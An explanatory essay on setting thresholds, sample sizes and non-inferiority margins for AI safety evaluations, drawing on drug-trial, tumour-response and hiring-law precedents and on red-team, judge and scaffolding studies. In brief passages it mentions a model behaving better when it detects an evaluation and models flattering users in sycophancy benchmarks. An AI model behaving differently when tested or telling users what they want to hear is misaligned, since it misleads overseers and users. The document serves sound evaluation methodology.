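When a company knows what its current safety measure achieves and wants to replace it with a cheaper one, it has to decide how much of the benefit it can accept losing. Drug regulators face the same decision when giving patients a placebo would be wrong, so a trial compares a new drug with an existing one instead.

The FDA's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) uses two margins. M1 is the whole effect the existing drug is assumed to have over a placebo, which researchers estimate from earlier trials. If the new drug is worse than the old one by less than M1, it still beats a placebo. M2 is the largest clinically acceptable loss of that effect. If M2 is half of M1, for example, the new drug must preserve at least half of the old one's benefit.

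A known benefit justifies the threshold, but only M1 comes from data. EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, objected to the draft guidance because the fraction to preserve was subjective and probably often not well understood. It proposed that meeting M1 should be enough to show that a drug works. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reported that the FDA kept M2 and did not redefine it. The fraction is a judgment, as EFSPI said, but without it the test would ask only whether a treatment has any benefit, not whether it preserves enough of the known one. Pink Sheet quotes the guidance as saying that the methods show a new treatment is effective, "not that it is as effective as the active comparator". Under M1 alone, a chatbot filter that is slightly better than no filter would pass.

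Suppose a measure has cut the rate of harmful answers from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and the company requires any replacement to preserve at least half of that benefit. The rate may then rise to 0.75 percent, which is 50 percent above its current level. A 40 percent rise, to 0.7 percent, would preserve 60 percent of the benefit. If the measure's effect were larger or smaller, a 40 percent rise would preserve a very different share of the benefit.

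| Harm the current measure removes | Benefit left after harm rises by 40% |
|---|---|
| 95% | 98% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 29% | None |
| 10% | Less than none: harm is 26% higher than with no measure |

A 40 percent rule therefore can't protect a measure with a small effect. If a filter removes 10 percent of harm, switching it off would raise harm by only 11 percent. The company could switch off any single measure that removes less than about 29 percent of the harm without reaching the threshold. A company that adopted such a measure because it passed the break-even rule needs a tolerance based on the measure's benefit, since a percentage of the remaining harm can exceed the entire benefit.

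### Tumours and job applicants

Cancer trials use criteria called RECIST to decide whether tumours are shrinking or growing. Under the 2009 version, a patient has a partial response if the summed diameters of selected tumours fall by at least 30 percent from the start of the trial. The disease has progressed if the sum rises by at least 20 percent, and by at least 5 millimetres, from the smallest value recorded during the trial.

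The 30 percent threshold comes mostly from older World Health Organization criteria, which multiplied two diameters of a tumour and required the product to fall by 50 percent. If a round tumour's diameter shrinks by 30 percent, that product falls by 51 percent, so the new criteria kept nearly the same limit in a different unit. The tumour's volume falls by 66 percent, so reporting volume would make the same drug look much better. The main argument for 50 percent was measurement error. In 1976, Moertel and Hanley had oncologists measure simulated tumours and found that error alone produced an apparent 25 percent shrinkage far more often than a 50 percent one. A 50 percent fall is therefore good evidence that a tumour has really shrunk, but it doesn't show that the patient will live longer.

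The 5-millimetre minimum addresses measurement error in small tumours, where a slight error is a large percentage of the tumour's size. A tumour that goes from 10 to 12 millimetres appears to have grown by 20 percent, but two people measuring the same scan could easily differ by 2 millimetres. A minimum number of extra cases would address the same problem with the rise from two harmful answers to three.

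The four-fifths rule in US employment law is a convention that federal agencies adopted in guidelines in 1978. They generally regard it as evidence of adverse impact if an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group. For example, an employer that hires 50 percent of the men who apply should hire at least 40 percent of the women. The rule compares the rates at which people are selected, and comparing the rates at which they are rejected can give a different result. If 98 percent of men and 90 percent of women pass a test, the ratio is 92 percent and the employer meets the rule, although women fail five times as often. If an employer hires 2 percent of men and 1.5 percent of women, the ratio is 75 percent and the employer falls short of the rule, although the gap is only five people in every thousand applicants.

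The agencies described four-fifths as a rule of thumb for directing their attention to serious discrepancies, not as a legal definition of discrimination. They also allowed for exceptions in both directions, such as large gaps based on very few applicants. An employer below four-fifths could still defend its test by showing that it predicted job performance. A conventional threshold is easier to accept when crossing it leads to an inquiry, because the inquiry can correct errors caused by a badly placed threshold. Four-fifths would be much harder to defend if every employer below it automatically lost in court.

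### Choosing a threshold by counting what it flags

Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026) chose their relative threshold differently in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, a test of AI models that describe pictures. They asked 15 models to describe the person in each of 200 images, then asked nine more times per image, each time adding that the person might have a different type of disability. This gave 1,800 pairs of descriptions per model. They counted a description as degraded if it scored at least 5 percent worse than the neutral description of the same image.

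To choose the 5 percent, they tried five candidates on two models and counted the pairs each one flagged. The table gives their results for regard, a measure of how respectfully a text describes someone.

| Threshold | GPT-4o | InternVL3-2B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.2% | 69.5% |
| 1% | 81.2% | 69.5% |
| 5% | 79.1% | 67.4% |
| 10% | 77.0% | 63.2% |
| 20% | 69.5% | 55.4% |

Panda and colleagues call 5 percent the most balanced choice, arguing that lower thresholds risk counting ordinary variation as bias and higher ones miss moderate degradation. But their main finding doesn't depend on this choice. At every threshold in the table, more than half of the descriptions got worse for each model, and GPT-4o did worse than InternVL3-2B on this measure.

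But the table can't show that 5 percent is the right threshold. To find out how much scores ordinarily vary, they could have compared pairs of neutral descriptions of the same image, perhaps after a harmless rewording of the prompt, and counted how many differed by 5 percent. They repeated the experiment with some randomness in the models' output, and the share of flagged pairs hardly changed. But that share could be stable even if the threshold were within the range of ordinary variation. The p-values don't help in choosing a threshold either, since the differences were significant at all five.

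The number of flagged cases also doesn't show whether a 5 percent drop in regard affects anyone. The study could have tested this by asking people with disabilities to read pairs of descriptions with drops of different sizes and say at what size the difference began to bother them. Two annotators, one of whom had worked with accessibility technology, checked a sample for stereotypes and unsupported guesses, but this tested the AI judge that the study used to detect those problems, not the 5 percent threshold.

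The formula also has the problem of a scale without a true zero, because one of the measures, VADER, scores the sentiment of a text from −1 to 1. The formula flags a pair if the neutral score minus the disability score is at least 5 percent of the neutral score. If the neutral score is −0.40, then 5 percent of it is −0.02, and the formula flags a disability score of −0.39 as a degradation although the sentiment has slightly improved. It also flags a pair if both scores are zero, although there is no difference between them.

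A safety team that chose its threshold this way would be deciding how many alarms it wanted. That can be reasonable if staff time is the limit. A team that can review 50 conversations a day might set the threshold to flag the worst 50. The threshold would then depend on the team's capacity, so it should change when the team hires another reviewer.

### When each release is compared only with the last

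Small losses compound, as they did over the ten updates that each added 5 percent to harm, so even a well-chosen threshold can fail if the baseline changes. The table shows a chatbot that starts with 90 percent safe answers and loses a tenth of its current share of safe answers with each release.

| Release | Safe answers | Change from the last release | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0% | −10% | −10% |
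| 2 | 72.9% | −10% | −19% |
| 3 | 65.6% | −10% | −27% |
| 4 | 59.0% | −10% | −34% |
| 5 | 53.1% | −10% | −41% |

Five losses of 10 percent leave 59 percent of the original rate, so the chatbot has passed the 40 percent limit although no single release came near it. A company that compared each release only with the previous one could have accepted a loss of 39 percent every time, which would leave 8 percent of the original rate after five releases.

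Comparing each release with a fixed early version prevents this, but it can hide a decline if the chatbot improved in the meantime. Suppose harmful answers fell from 2 percent in the first version to 0.5 percent in a later one, and a new version brings them back up to 1.5 percent. The new rate is 25 percent lower than the first version's, even though it has tripled from its lowest point. RECIST avoids this problem by measuring growth from the smallest size a tumour reached during the trial. A company could likewise use its safest version so far as the baseline.

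The lowest rate on record is partly luck, though. If a company tests ten equally safe versions, and each test is large enough to produce about 100 harmful answers, the lowest count will typically be about 85. The next version, if it is just as safe, will then look about 18 percent worse than the record. The company can avoid this by retesting the reference version alongside each new one, with the same prompts and the same grader. Retesting also accounts for changes in the test. If testers have invented better attacks since last year, the old version's rate will go up too, so the company won't mistake the effect of the new attacks for a decline in the chatbot's safety.

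### Putting a threshold to the test

Suppose a company's current chatbot gives harmful answers in 0.5 percent of its 10 million conversations a year. A proposed version would avoid 40,000 wrongful refusals, a benefit the company values at $20,000, but it may give more harmful answers. Someone suggests blocking the release if harmful answers rise by 40 percent. Before adopting that threshold, the company should write down exactly what it will count, which version it will compare against, and which conversations it will use.

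It can then apply the break-even rule. A 40 percent rise would add 20,000 harmful answers a year. If one in 1,000 of those answers injures someone, that is 20 injuries a year. A 40 percent limit is then defensible if an injury costs about $1,000, but a thousand times too loose if an injury costs $1 million.

The company should also check limits on either side of 40 percent. At 30 percent, the break-even cost of an injury is about $1,330, and at 50 percent it is $800. Few companies could estimate the cost of an injury closely enough to choose between those figures, so a long argument over 30, 40 or 50 percent is pointless. If moving the limit from 40 to 30 percent would reverse the decision, the company should report that the decision is close.

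The limit must also be well above the differences that chance is likely to produce. With 4,000 test conversations per version, the company would expect 20 harmful answers from each, and a new version that was exactly as safe as the old one would appear at least 40 percent worse about 15 percent of the time. Levey and colleagues recommended a second blood test to confirm that a patient's GFR had really fallen, and the company could likewise repeat its whole test with fresh conversations. Requiring both results to exceed 40 percent would reduce false alarms to about 2 percent, but a version that really was 40 percent worse would exceed the limit in both tests only about a quarter of the time. A larger test is better, because with 40,000 conversations per version, fewer than one in 1,000 equally safe versions would reach the limit by chance.

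An absolute limit can be combined with the relative one in two ways, with opposite effects. RECIST counts growth only when it reaches both 20 percent and 5 millimetres, which prevents false alarms when the numbers are small. A company could instead act if either limit is crossed, for example if harmful answers rise by 40 percent or exceed 0.6 percent of conversations. This catches large amounts of harm that the relative limit alone would miss. For the worst harms, requiring a minimum number of cases would be a mistake, because a single answer with working instructions for a chemical weapon justifies an investigation.

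Finally, the company has to decide what happens when a version crosses the limit. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) advise developers to start with the decision that a safety test will inform. They want thresholds that closely match the threat and are easy to measure, and they want experts to settle disagreements while designing the test.

A strict cutoff can still lead to opposite verdicts on nearly identical results. If the old version gives 100 harmful answers in 20,000 conversations, a new version would pass with 139 and fail with 141. Alongi and colleagues recommend reporting the probability that the true effect is beyond the threshold. That probability would be about 48 percent with 139 harmful answers and 52 percent with 141, if the company had no prior reason to expect a particular result. Neither figure is a good basis for releasing or abandoning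 a product, so the plan should include a middle course, such as running a larger test or releasing the version to a few users. A lower limit, perhaps 20 percent, could trigger a review of the harmful answers. Since a review takes little effort and can correct a false alarm, it would be good enough to set this lower limit by convention.

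## Measuring an effect that small, and reading the result

Once a company has set a threshold, it needs a test large enough to show whether the true effect is above or below it. A test that is too small will usually miss a small effect, and when it does detect one, it will overestimate its size.

### How many cases a test needs

For two groups of equal size, 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level requires this many cases in each group:

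$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If the true effect were exactly that large, half of all tests would miss it, because estimates fall below the truth as often as above it. If the true effect were another 0.84 standard errors larger, one in five tests would miss it.

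| d | Cases per group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 393 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 |
| 0.02 | 39,245 |

Halving the effect size quadruples the sample needed to detect it, because the formula divides by d squared. The filter from the first section has a d of 0.05, so its test of 20,000 conversations per group was three times as large as necessary.

For a change in a rate, the formula uses the spread that each rate implies:

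$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Detecting a fall from 1 to 0.5 percent takes about 4,700 conversations per version. (Cohen's h gave 4,500 because it approximates the sampling error slightly differently.) Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gets 4,670 and compares this with eight widely used test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 questions. Their chances of detecting the halving ranged from 15 to 59 percent. A developer that halved its harmful answers and checked the result on AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests, would have a 23 percent chance of detecting the improvement. More common harms are easier to study, since detecting a fall from 8 to 4 percent takes only about 550 conversations per version.

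If the sample size is already fixed, the analyst can calculate the smallest effect the test could reliably detect, which is 2.8 standard errors. *JudgeSense* gives this figure for each combination of judge and task. In 36 of the 87 combinations with usable results, the estimated effect was below that figure. *JudgeSense* describes such results as uninformative, which is too harsh for some of them. In its own exploratory test, 68 of the 87 were significant, so at least 17 of the 36 must have been. A result about two standard errors from zero is decent evidence of an effect's direction, though a poor guide to its size.

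### Why significant results from small tests are too large

Suppose many companies test the filter, and its true d is 0.05. The table shows what they would find with tests of different sizes.

| Conversations per version | Chance of a significant result | Smallest significant estimate | Average significant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 6,280 | 80% | 0.035 | 0.056 |
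| 20,000 | Over 99% | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The last column covers only estimates in the right direction. As the first section explained, only unusually large estimates reach significance in a small test. With 1,000 conversations per version, the significant estimates in the right direction average more than twice the true effect. With 100, they average nearly seven times the true effect, and about one significant result in six wrongly suggests that the filter makes answers more harmful.

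A manager who receives a significant result from a small test should ask for the smallest estimate that could have been significant. If even that estimate is implausibly large for the measure, the published figure is mostly luck. The manager can then have a new test run and use its estimate, whether or not it is significant. Averaging the estimates from all the tests also works, provided nobody has discarded the disappointing ones.

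### Running both versions on the same prompts

A company can often measure an effect more precisely, without more conversations, by giving the same prompts to both versions. Some prompts draw harmful answers from almost any chatbot and others never do, and comparing two answers to the same prompt removes that variation. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) prefers such comparisons for this reason.

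If the two scores on a prompt have correlation $\rho$, the test needs $15.7(1-\rho)/d^2$ prompts. With the correlation of 0.9 assumed earlier for the filter, that is 628 prompts, compared with 6,280 conversations in each of two unrelated groups.

For yes-or-no outcomes, only the prompts whose result changes between versions provide evidence about the measure's effect. Suppose harmful answers fall from 1 to 0.5 percent. If the measure fixes half of the harmful answers and creates no new ones, the test needs about 1,600 prompts. If it fixes 0.75 percent of all answers but makes another 0.25 percent harmful, the net gain is the same but the test needs about 3,100. If the two versions fail independently of each other, pairing doesn't reduce the number of prompts needed, which returns to about 4,700.

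The analysis has to keep the pairs together, because a formula for unrelated groups loses the precision gained by pairing. Pairing isn't possible with real users, because they don't have the same conversation twice. For tests with them, the company has to assign people to versions at random and use a larger sample.

### Repeated answers and related prompts

Asking the same prompt ten times gives less information than asking ten different prompts once. If a chatbot answers a prompt badly the first time, it will probably do so again. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

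$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of answers per prompt, and $\rho$ is now the correlation between answers to the same prompt, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. With 50 prompts, four answers to each and a correlation of 0.4, the 200 answers are equivalent to about 91 independent ones. Even a million answers per prompt would be equivalent to only 125, so beyond a few repetitions the company needs new prompts.

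The same formula applies to prompts written from a common template. In Kaur's example, having 25 prompts per template with a correlation of only 0.1 reduces the effective sample to 29 percent of its apparent size.

It also matters whether a report counts prompts or answers. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt and did not say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate of harmful answers, which is the more relevant rate for users.

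Models can form clusters as well. The 25 judges in *JudgeSense* came from eight vendors, and one vendor supplied seven of the judges. A vendor's models share training data and methods, so they tend to have the same weaknesses. Treating the judges as independent made the standard errors too small by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6.

### What can swamp a small effect

Testing more prompts reduces the error from having sampled only some of the possible ones. It may not reduce other errors, which can be much larger than a small safety effect.

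In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on its own solutions to maths problems, then tested whether it had become more willing to comply with harmful requests. On a set of 10 prompts, the refusal rate fell by 10 points, which seemed to confirm earlier reports that this kind of training can erode safety. On 50 prompts with four answers to each, the loss mostly disappeared, with three runs of the test showing falls of 5, 1 and 0.5 points.

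They also ran the 50-prompt test three times on a model trained by a different method. The refusal rate fell by 1.5 points in the first run, 11.5 in the second and 0.5 in the third. The model was the same each time, so the differences came only from randomness in its answers. The 11.5-point fall was statistically significant, and a team that had done only that run could have published it as a safety finding.

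Treating all 200 answers as independent would give a standard error of 3.2 to 3.5 points, but allowing for repeated answers raised it to between 4.4 and 5.7. The smallest change the test could reliably detect was therefore around 11 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that any real change is smaller than that. This is a little too strong, because a test with 80 percent power to detect an 11-point change still misses it one time in five, and the confidence interval from the significant run extends to a loss of 19.6 points.

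Even a model that nobody has changed can appear to get worse. Xu and colleagues gave a model they had not trained the same 200 maths problems twice, on the setting that should always produce the same answer. The second time, it failed nine problems it had solved before and solved six it had failed. Most of these changes occurred because servers process requests in batches, which slightly alters the rounding in the model's calculations. Sending the requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

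A company can measure this kind of noise by testing the old version against itself, but it should do so more than once. In one part of the study, the researchers counted problems that a model never solved in 128 attempts but solved at least twice in another 128. When they compared the untrained model with itself, so that any such case was a false alarm, the false alarm rate was 5.8 percent across all 110 comparisons that the data allowed. A single comparison had found no such cases among 25 problems, which made the count seem free of false alarms.

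Retraining adds another source of variation. Xu and colleagues trained the model three times by one method, changing only the random seed, and its accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. A company about to release one trained model needs to know only how that model behaves. But to find out whether a training method makes chatbots safer, it has to train several models, because testing one of them on more prompts can't show how the next would turn out.

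The instructions given to an AI judge can matter more than any of this. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one answer from each of six models to each of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, another popular test suite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every answer under twelve differently worded sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that it called harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent. Changing only the surface wording, with the judge's persona and method fixed, could move the figure by 20 percentage points. GPT-4.1's share varied by only 2.1 points across all twelve sets.

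Zhang had no human verdicts to compare with, so the experiment can't show which wording is right. It does show that a company must give the judge identical instructions for both versions of a chatbot, because a stricter judge could make one version look less safe. The format in which a test asks for answers can shift the score too. Even with identical instructions, the measured difference between two models can depend on the wording. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful answers was 10 points higher than GPT-4.1's under one wording and 32 points higher under another. GLM-5 was rated safer than Claude Sonnet under some wordings and less safe under others. Repeating the comparison with several wordings is an easy way to find out whether a small effect depends on one of them.

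A judge's mistakes can also differ between versions, for example if one version adds warnings that raise its score. Arawjo shows how a real judge in "substantial agreement" with human raters could produce a highly significant but false finding, and advises against running any statistical tests on raw judge scores.

The suggested correction is called prediction-powered inference. The judge grades every answer, people also grade a small random sample, and the average gap between their grades and the judge's in that sample is used to correct the judge's overall figure. Suppose the judge reports a fall in harmful answers from 4 to 3 percent, but the human sample shows that the judge undercounts harm by 0.1 percentage points for the old version and 0.8 for the new one. The corrected fall is from 4.1 to 3.8 percent, less than a third of what the judge reported.

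This correction has its own sampling error. If people and the judge disagree on 5 percent of 200 labelled answers, the correction for one version has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is too large to detect a half-point effect. A company that wants to show a small effect with an AI judge needs either very many human labels or a judge that is almost never wrong.

### Testing against a margin

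An ordinary significance test checks whether the data are compatible with no difference. A company that wants to release a slightly riskier version needs a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data are compatible with an unacceptable difference. For example, it might tolerate a rise in harmful answers of less than 0.5 percentage points, a margin it derived from costs and harms.

1. It writes down the margin, then tests 10,000 conversations with each version.
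2. The old version gives 100 harmful answers and the new one 115. The difference is 0.15 points, with a standard error of 0.146.
3. It subtracts the margin from the difference and divides by the standard error: (0.15 − 0.5) / 0.146 = −2.4.
4. Because this is below −1.645, the cutoff for a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, the company can reject a worsening of 0.5 points or more (p = 0.008).

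An equivalence test also checks whether the new version could be better by 0.5 points or more. Here the test statistic is (0.15 + 0.5) / 0.146 = 4.5, which is above 1.645, so the company can reject that possibility too and say that the versions differ by less than 0.5 points in either direction. For most releases the non-inferiority test is enough, since it isn't a problem if the new version is much safer.

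A confidence interval leads to the same conclusions. The 90 percent interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.39 points, entirely within the margin. As the online textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* explains, the interval is 90 percent because each of the two tests allows a 5 percent error on its own side. Running two tests requires no correction because both have to succeed.

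If the company had tested only 2,000 conversations per version and found 20 and 23 harmful answers, the difference would again be 0.15 points, but the 90 percent interval would run from −0.39 to 0.69, so the new version would fail the non-inferiority test. An ordinary significance test finds no significant difference in either case (p = 0.30 for the larger test and 0.65 for the smaller). A company that released new versions whenever it found "no significant increase in harm" would therefore release this one in both cases. It could pass almost any version by keeping its tests small, whereas a small sample makes a non-inferiority test harder to pass.

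These tests need large samples too. With a 1 percent baseline and a margin of 0.5 points, reaching 80 percent power takes about 4,900 conversations per version if the new version is exactly as safe as the old one, about 8,000 if it is 0.1 points worse, and about 22,000 if it is 0.25 points worse. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* warns against planning for a true difference of zero when there is good reason to expect a small one, because the smaller sample makes an inconclusive result more likely.

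The chapter also recommends setting the margin in the outcome's own units instead of d. A margin of d = 0.1 equals a different number of points depending on the sample's standard deviation, so the margin would depend partly on the data being tested against it.

### Reading the interval

The table applies a margin of 0.5 points to a safety measure meant to reduce harmful answers. A positive number is a reduction. Each drawing runs from −1.5 to 1.5 points. Equals signs show the interval, and colons mark −0.5, 0 and 0.5 wherever the interval doesn't cover them.

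| 95% interval, in points | Position | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 1.3 | `..........:....:....:.=======..` | Matters |
| 0.2 to 0.9 | `..........:....:.========......` | Real, but of unsettled importance |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | `..........:....:====:..........` | Real, but too small to matter |
| −0.2 to 0.3 | `..........:..======.:..........` | Too small to matter |
| −0.3 to 0.8 | `..........:.============.......` | Inconclusive |
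| −1.2 to −0.6 | `...=======:....:....:..........` | Matters, but makes things worse |

A 95 percent interval is slightly stricter than an equivalence test requires, but using one interval for every verdict keeps the table simple. An ordinary significance test would classify the intervals from 0.7 to 1.3, 0.2 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.4 all as "significant", and those from −0.2 to 0.3 and −0.3 to 0.8 both as "not significant".

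More data can change the conclusion even if the estimate stays the same. In an example from *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, two groups differ in mood by 0.32 points on a rating scale, and a difference under 0.5 points is treated as too small to matter. The result is inconclusive with 15 people per group, but 200 per group is enough to conclude that the difference is real and below that margin.

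A company can sometimes decide whether to keep a measure without knowing precisely how large its effect is. If the interval runs from −0.8 to 0.2 points, the measure might be harmless or might do serious damage, but it almost certainly doesn't produce a benefit of 0.5 points. The company can drop it without another test.

*JudgeSense* has examples of two of these verdicts, although its tasks don't concern safety. It measures the effect of rewording as the agreement a judge loses beyond its ordinary disagreement with itself, and its threshold is a loss of 0.02. The average loss was 0.181 when judges rated how well a summary held together and 0.057 when they checked facts. Both are clearly above the threshold, so the verdict is "matters". The loss was 0.045 when judges chose the better of two responses and 0.034 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. These losses are significantly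 different from zero but do not significantly exceed 0.02 after correction for running four tests, so the effects are real but their importance is unsettled. The threshold was set after the first judge's results, which makes even the "matters" verdicts weaker than they would be with a margin fixed in advance.

The margin affects how large a test has to be. If a measure truly cuts harmful answers from 1 to 0.5 percent and the margin is 0.5 points, no test of any size could reliably show that the measure matters, because the true effect equals the margin and half of all estimates would fall below it. If the margin were 0.25 points, a test with 80 percent power would need about 18,700 conversations per version. That is four times as many as it takes to show that the effect isn't zero, because the true effect is half as far from the margin as from zero.

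The stated result should include the margin. "The new version is as safe as the old one" claims too much, since a difference smaller than the margin may still exist. The company could instead write, "We can rule out an increase in harmful answers of 0.5 percentage points or more, at a 5 percent error rate."

### When a test finds no harm at all

If a chatbot gives no harmful answers in a test, the estimated rate is zero and so is the usual standard error, which would suggest perfect certainty. The upper limit has to come from a different calculation. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ harmless answers in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95 percent limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

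$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If there are no harmful answers in $n$ conversations, the rate of harmful answers is probably below about 3 divided by $n$. This is known as the rule of three. The limit is 1 percent for 300 conversations and 0.1 percent for 3,000. If there is one harmful answer, the limit rises to about 4.7 divided by $n$, and if there are two, to about 6.3 divided by $n$.

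If a model gives no harmful answers to AdvBench's 520 prompts, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57 percent, or one in 174. At 10 million conversations a year, that would allow up to 57,000 harmful answers. The company shouldn't expect that many, but its test hasn't ruled them out.

The limit also applies only to conversations like those in the test. Kaur found that prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench resemble others from the same suite more than three times as closely as they resemble ordinary user queries. Most users aren't trying to get harmful answers, so the true rate across ordinary traffic may be far below the limit. The rate could be far above the limit for a new kind of attack that the suite doesn't contain.

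A test that finds no harmful answers is also weak evidence of improvement. If the old version gave three harmful answers and the new one gave none in a test of the same size, the p-value is 0.25. The difference would be significant only if the old version had given at least six.

### What red-team tests can establish about rare harms

In a red-team test, people or programs try to make a model do something harmful. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat a negative result as a claim that needs its own test, in which the developer sets a threshold rate and checks whether the data show that the true rate is below it. They report that several widely cited evaluations that found no dangerous capability had too few trials to support the policy claims based on them.

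They also propose checking the evidence as it arrives and stopping once it is strong enough in either direction. This can cut the average number of trials by up to 40 percent when the capability is absent. The stopping limits have to be calculated in advance, because repeatedly checking an ordinary p-value and stopping when it drops below 0.05 raises the false alarm rate far above 5 percent.

Kaur asks how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. Suppose a developer thinks a model's rate of harmful answers is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.05 percent. The chance of getting no harmful answers to 520 prompts is 59 percent at the higher rate and 77 percent at the lower rate. A clean result therefore reduces the probability of the higher rate only from 50 to about 44 percent. If the two possible rates were 1 and 0.5 percent, the same result would reduce it to about 7 percent.

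The next table shows how many prompts are needed if every answer is harmless. The middle column gives the number at which a model with the stated rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of producing only harmless answers. The last column gives the number at which the odds shift a hundredfold from the stated rate towards half that rate. Kaur calculates that someone needs this shift if they start from even odds and consider an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay.

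| Rate of harmful answers | Less than a 5% chance of a clean result | Hundredfold shift in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 921,028 |

Kaur assumes a practical limit of 100,000 independent trials and concludes that below a certain rate, no fixed set of prompts can provide meaningful reassurance. For only a doubling of the odds, that rate is about 1.4 in 100,000. A large developer could afford to generate a million answers, but writing a million prompts different enough to count as independent is much harder. Yet at 10 million conversations a year, a rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce 100 harmful answers, and if those were instructions for a chemical weapon, the developer would need to know.

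Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence than a long list of prompts. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that succeeds 90 percent of the time against an unsafe model and 10 percent of the time against an acceptable one. If one campaign fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. A fixed set of prompts would have to produce about 4,400 harmless answers to shift the odds as much towards a harmful-answer rate of 0.05 percent rather than 0.1 percent.

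How far a failed campaign shifts the odds depends on the difference between the two success rates. If the campaign also succeeded against 85 percent of acceptable models, five failures in a row would shift the odds less than one failure of the better campaign. Developers usually publish only how often an attack succeeded, which isn't enough to tell these cases apart. To find out how often a campaign detects a dangerous capability, they need to try it on a model known to have that capability.

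Each campaign counts as a single trial, even if an expert sends a hundred messages during it, because each message depends on the answers to earlier ones. Five independent campaigns would need five fresh starts, preferably by different people. The calculation also assumes that the model doesn't recognise the test. If the model behaves better when it detects an evaluation, a failed campaign is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

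## Looking beneath the average

A company can measure an average effect very precisely and still not know which users it affects. Suppose 1 percent of a chatbot's users are at risk. A safety measure improves their outcomes by a full standard deviation and does nothing for anyone else. The average improvement is then 0.01 standard deviations, a twentieth of what Cohen called small. In general, the average is a weighted sum:

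$$\bar{d} = \sum_g w_g d_g$$

Here $w_g$ is the share of users in group $g$ and $d_g$ is the effect on that group. Very different patterns can have the same average.

| What the measure does | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Everyone improves by 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1% improve by 1, and nobody else changes | 0.01 |
| 50.5% improve by 1, and 49.5% get worse by 1 | 0.01 |

A company that looks only at the average needs about 157,000 users per version to detect an effect of 0.01. If it can tell who is at risk, it needs about 16 at-risk users per version, and it could find them by screening 1,600.

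### The same software, five models

Developers often wrap a model in a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, splits a task into steps or has the model check its own work. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether scaffolds change scores on safety benchmarks. Six leading models answered 2,617 questions each, once directly and once through each of three scaffolds. After exclusions, Gringras analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 answers. Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data.

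The ReAct scaffold lets the model reason in steps and use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, and the first copy may revise it once. In map-reduce, the model splits a question into parts, answers each separately and combines the results.

One of the four benchmarks measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It has 500 questions that reveal the user's opinions, and the score is the percentage of answers that don't agree with the user. Five models have usable results.

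| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Change under map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 34.2 | +0.4 |

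Averaged across the five models, the change under map-reduce has a Cohen's h of about 0.01, but Opus got worse (h = 0.34) and Llama 4 got better (h = 0.48). With 500 questions per model, both changes are more than five standard errors from zero, so chance can't explain them. A company that uses Opus needs the figure for Opus rather than the average.

The average also depends on which models are in it. Gringras's earlier forum post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, reported average gains of 2.1 to 2.5 points for all three scaffolds, but those figures included a sixth model, Gemini 3 Pro. Gringras later excluded its sycophancy results because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced the answers. The direct scores for the other five models hardly changed between the two accounts. Without Gemini, though, the average gains for ReAct and map-reduce almost disappear, and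 only the multi-agent gain of 2.1 points remains.

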